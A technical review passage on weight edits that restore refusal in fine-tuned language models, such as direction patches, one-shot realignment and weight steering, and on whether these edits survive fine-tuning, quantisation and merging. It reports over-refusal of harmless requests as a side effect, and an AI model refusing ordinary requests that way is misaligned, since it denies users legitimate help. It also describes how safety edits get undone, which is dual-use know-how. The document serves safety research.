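At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions. At the template's last token, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, and those the model answered had moved furthest. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained at this token (rank correlation −0.87). The last row shows that fine-tuning disturbs this token in general, but the loss of refusal was much more closely related to the loss of harm separation than to the loss of length information.

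The signal at the request was less intact for requests from other datasets, where its median retention in the weakened versions was 0.84. The probes were also less accurate on these requests, even in the original models.

The harmfulness direction at the request kept all its separation, while the refusal direction at the end of the template kept only 43%. Cao and colleagues did not test whether an edit can rebuild the link between the two directions. The drift may also accompany the loss of refusal without causing it. ROSI restored some refusal in models tuned to ignore safety, but mostly when a system prompt helped bring out the direction. Taking the direction from the original model avoids that difficulty.

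### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, proposed computing a patch once from an aligned model and loading it into any model with the same ancestor. For a write matrix W and a safety direction v of length 1, the patch is

ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

The patch has the same form as projecting out a direction, but with the opposite sign. It contains the aligned model's W, so the repaired block's output along v equals the fine-tuned block's output along v plus λ times the aligned block's for the same input. Suppose that on a harmful request the aligned block would add 10 units toward refusal and the fine-tuned block adds only 4. With λ = 0.2, the patch raises the 4 to 6. Many blocks receive a patch, so these small additions accumulate.

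The researchers compared three ways of computing v:

- **Plain mean.** They average the activations over all prompts, with no subtraction.
- **Benchmark contrast.** They subtract the mean for harmless benchmark prompts from the mean for harmful ones.
- **Replay contrast.** The aligned model answers the prompts, three AI judges label its answers, and the researchers compute the difference from these labels.

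Each has two forms. The global form takes one direction from a middle layer and uses it to edit every block and the token embeddings, usually with λ = 1. The layer-by-layer form gives each block its own direction and changes only that block's attention and MLP write matrices, with λ = 0.2 in the smaller models.

Han and Takahashi tested the patches on eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four of Qwen3-1.7B, mostly fine-tuned models that other people had published. They converted the results of 15 benchmarks to scores out of 100, where higher is always better. The table shows the average change in points, with Llama first and Qwen second.

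| Direction and form | Safety | Cyber misuse | Harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, global | +2.0 / +5.5 | +5.7 / +13.9 | +1.0 / −9.5 | −0.4 / −15.9 |
| Benchmark contrast, global | +9.1 / +12.2 | +5.0 / +26.8 | −5.5 / −21.8 | −2.5 / −12.8 |
| Replay contrast, global | +2.3 / +1.7 | +4.4 / +2.9 | +0.1 / −1.4 | +0.6 / −5.4 |
| Plain mean, by layer | −2.4 / +5.7 | +3.2 / +0.6 | +2.1 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −2.7 |
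| Benchmark contrast, by layer | +8.5 / +3.5 | +2.9 / +9.0 | −2.1 / −1.9 | 0.0 / +0.7 |
| Replay contrast, by layer | +7.1 / +1.6 | +3.9 / +6.3 | −0.8 / −0.2 | −0.1 / +0.3 |

The layer-by-layer contrasts gave the best balance. In the Llama group, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by 4.9 points on average, and the benchmark contrast raised it by more than that. The unpatched Qwen models had a slightly higher average safety score than the original model, but their score for answering harmless requests was 20.1 points lower, which a patch that adds refusal cannot repair.

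The size of the safety gain depends heavily on how one counts refusals. All three judges agreed on only 22% of answers. The Llama gain of 8.5 points rises to 26.6 if any one judge's vote is enough to count an answer as a refusal, and falls to 1.2 if a search for stock phrases replaces the judges. Using only one judge can even turn the gain into a loss. The ability result for Llama is also weak evidence, because the original 1B model scored only 16.9 out of 100.

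On the same Llama models, the patch raised safety more than two earlier methods did. SafetyLock, which steers activations at run time, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 13.8. RESTA adds the difference between the aligned model's weights and those of a copy trained to misbehave. It raised safety by 5.9 points and the harmless-request score by 1.6, so it may be the better choice where over-refusal matters most.

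#### Models that got worse

Although the averages don't show it, the mean of the four scores fell with the layer-by-layer benchmark contrast in 7 of the 20 models tested (the 20 include the larger models). Three of the seven were Vikhr-Instruct (−1.8 points), a cybersecurity assistant (−1.1) and a coding model (−2.0), all in the small Llama group. The other four were a safety classifier and a model with its refusals removed, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, and a pruned coding model and another model with its refusals removed, both based on Qwen3.5 27B. Across the four 27B models, safety rose by 5.6 points on average, but the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6.

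A model's refusal direction does not predict whether the patch will help. One Llama model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.18 with the original, yet its mean score rose by 6.5 points. Vikhr-Instruct got worse even though its direction had a similarity of 0.98.

The choice of harmless prompts explains part of the problem. When Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless benchmark prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, Vikhr-Instruct's mean score rose by 0.5 points instead of falling by 1.8. A Qwen model trained on harmful data also improved, although its safety gain shrank from 4.6 points to 1.6. They chose these two models because the patch had done badly on them, so the new prompts may help other models less.

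All the test prompts were new questions from the same benchmarks as the fitting prompts. They included fixed jailbreak prompts but no attacks optimised against the patched model.

### Two repairs that use gradient training

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them on a single refusal. The contrastive weight steering method in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* uses the difference in weights between two fine-tuned copies of a model.

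| Repair | Data | Computation | Main refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Direction Adapter | About 6,000 prompts | One to two minutes on one GPU for each family of small models | New questions from the fitting benchmarks |
| One safety example | One harmful request with a refusal, chosen from 256 | One to two GPU minutes for each model | Direct harmful requests from other datasets |
| Contrastive weight steering | Two sets of example answers | Two LoRA fine-tuning runs for each behaviour | Harmful requests worded as mathematics problems |

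#### Realignment with one example

Zhang and colleagues used an example that pairs a question about how to get past system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. Their search favours an example that brings the model's answers to harmful requests back toward those of the original model while leaving its answers on the new task unchanged. They then trained the model on the chosen example for ten passes. The table shows attack success in percent.

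| Model | Original | After training on 100 harmful examples | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The repair worked equally well after training on harmless data. Fine-tuning Llama to summarise dialogues had raised attack success to 30.9%, and the repair lowered it to zero without affecting the summaries. GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer. In Llama 2, using a general refusal as the example lowered attack success from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%, whereas using a refusal to write malware lowered it only to 16.4%.

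To explain why one example is enough, Zhang and colleagues examined its gradient, the weight change that would most rapidly make the refusal more likely. In each of four models, 20 directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the gradient's squared size. The gradient's low rank is partly due to the example being short, since each token adds only one rank-one term to a matrix's gradient. The better evidence is that the gradient's main directions overlapped by 75% to 94% with those of the average gradient over many refusals.

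The researchers also turned this gradient into a one-time edit by keeping its 20 largest components and multiplying them by a strength α. In Llama 2, attacks still often succeeded when α was below 0.8, and the model refused too many harmless requests when α was above 1.2. The researchers did not run an over-refusal benchmark on the models repaired by training. Those models kept their scores on ordinary tasks, but such tasks contain few requests that look harmful.

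#### Contrastive weight steering

This method starts by having a model answer simple questions under two system prompts, one asking for the desired behaviour and one for its opposite. One copy of the model learns from each set of answers, with the system prompts removed. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the steered model has the weights

θ′ = θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

where k is the strength. The subtraction cancels changes common to both copies, such as learning the format of the answers. The starting weights θ can belong to the original model or to one of its fine-tuned descendants.

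The refusal test used a model trained never to refuse mathematics problems. The researchers' refusal data contained only blatantly harmful questions, but the test questions were harmful requests written as mathematics problems. Weight steering restored refusal, while activation steering with the same refusal data did not. Mixing refusals into the original training also generalised surprisingly well, so a developer who still controls that training may not need a separate repair. The researchers measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests.

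*C-ΔΘ* gives more evidence about those side effects. It uses the same kind of subtraction, between a copy trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, but restricts the changes to selected MLP components. For crime-related requests, the edited Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones, compared with 86.0% and 15.4% without the selection. For hate speech, selection did not have this advantage in this model. The crime edit also raised refusals on WildJailbreak from 32.0% to 83.8%, so its effect extended well beyond the plain requests used in training.

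### What can happen to an edit later

Anyone who has an open model's weights can change them again, so an edit can't stop someone determined to undo it. Durability checks test whether the edit survives ordinary handling of the model. Published studies have tested refusal edits under further fine-tuning and in combination with other edits, but apparently none has tested how quantisation or merging affects an activation-based edit that adds refusal.

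#### Further fine-tuning

Experiments by Glass and colleagues suggest that whether an edit lasts depends largely on the new training data. Their example answers contained only about 0.1% refusals, yet training on them undid most of the effect of an edit that had lowered refusal. An edit that shortened answers kept 73% of its effect on average after the same training. With reinforcement learning on a different dataset, both edits kept almost all of their effect. Results also varied widely between models. After training on example answers, Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the refusal edit's effect, while SOLAR 10.7B kept none.

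An edit that adds refusal can instead be weakened by examples of answering whatever the user asks, which are common in instruction data. But the edit may also be easier to keep, because it strengthens something the model has already learned. The only direct evidence on this is the ROSI test on Llama 2 7B, in which an edit made before fine-tuning preserved nearly all of the model's refusals.

Fine-tuning can also undo edits that store facts. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that LoRA training cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2 from 93.2% to 50.5%. AlphaEdit places edits in the null space of existing knowledge, and the suggested explanation is that new training can overwrite that space freely. Safety edits confined to a null space might have the same weakness. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survived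 fine-tuning less well than facts the model already knew.

#### Quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. If these values are 0.1 apart, changing a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 has no effect, since both round to 0.5. But if many weights change by 0.02, about one in five will cross a rounding boundary and move by the full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. An edit spread over many weights should therefore mostly survive simple rounding, with some added noise, while a small edit to a few weights could disappear.

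The evidence on how quantisation affects safety training in general is mixed. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes the results for quantisation after training as inconclusive, but finds that training a model with quantisation in the loop tends to weaken safety. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that the effect can go in either direction depending on the model and method, and cites a finding that the refusal direction survives 8-bit quantisation. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a more worrying result, that quantisation restored up to 83% of the sensitive information that models had supposedly unlearned.

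#### Merging

People merge models by combining the weights of several versions. An equal average of an edited model and an unedited relative gives

½(W₁ + ΔW) + ½W₂ = ½(W₁ + W₂) + ½ΔW

so only half of the edit remains. The effect on refusal could shrink by more or less than half, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) found that safety scores on a toxicity test fell as the researchers merged chat models back toward their base models. In *Model Merging for Knowledge Editing* (2025), merging reduced an edited model's accuracy on edited facts by about 5%. Keeping refusal is not enough if the model can no longer recognise harm. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) tested merges of a model trained to classify harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them, and described the outcome as refusal overwriting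 recognition.

#### A second edit

A later edit can weaken an earlier one if their directions overlap. Suppose the first edit pushes along v and the second projects out a direction u, both of length 1. The share of the first push that remains along v is

1 − (u·v)²

With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the second edit removes a quarter of the push. If the directions are perpendicular, it removes none.

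The most direct published test combined *C-ΔΘ* edits for two or three harm categories in Llama 3.2 3B. Each edit's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests stayed within about two percentage points of its result when applied alone. All the edits added refusal and came from the same method, so they were less likely to conflict than, for example, a safety edit and an edit that makes the model more agreeable.

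### A procedure for checking durability

1. **Record the starting point.** Test the original and edited models on the same held-out prompts, including direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look risky and ordinary tasks.
2. **Fine-tune copies of both models.** Use general instructions in some runs and a narrow task in others, with at least three random seeds. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, changing only the seed moved harmful compliance by up to 26 percentage points.
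3. **Quantise fresh copies of both.** Test every format that users will run, because a result at 8 bits may not hold at 4.
4. **Merge fresh copies of both with a likely partner.** Try several proportions and include a partner without safety training.
5. **Add a second edit.** Apply the two edits in both orders, and compute the overlap between their directions beforehand.
6. **Test likely combinations.** A user may fine-tune the model and then quantise it, so the final file needs its own test.

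After each change, the engineer can compare the edited and unedited models:

remaining benefit = refusal rate with the edit − refusal rate without it

Measuring how well an edit lasts as a percentage of its original benefit can mislead when that benefit was small. In the ROSI test on Llama 2, the edit initially raised the refusal rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but after fine-tuning, the edited model's refusal rate was 15.9 points higher than the unedited model's. Comparing the two models' refusal rates on harmless requests shows whether over-refusal has grown.

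Checking that the edit is still in the weights can't replace these tests, because in experiments by Glass and colleagues, models regained their old behaviour while the edit stayed almost intact. If refusal has weakened, the engineer can compute a new direction, repair the model again and repeat the tests. Reapplying the old patch may not work if the model has come to rely on other directions.
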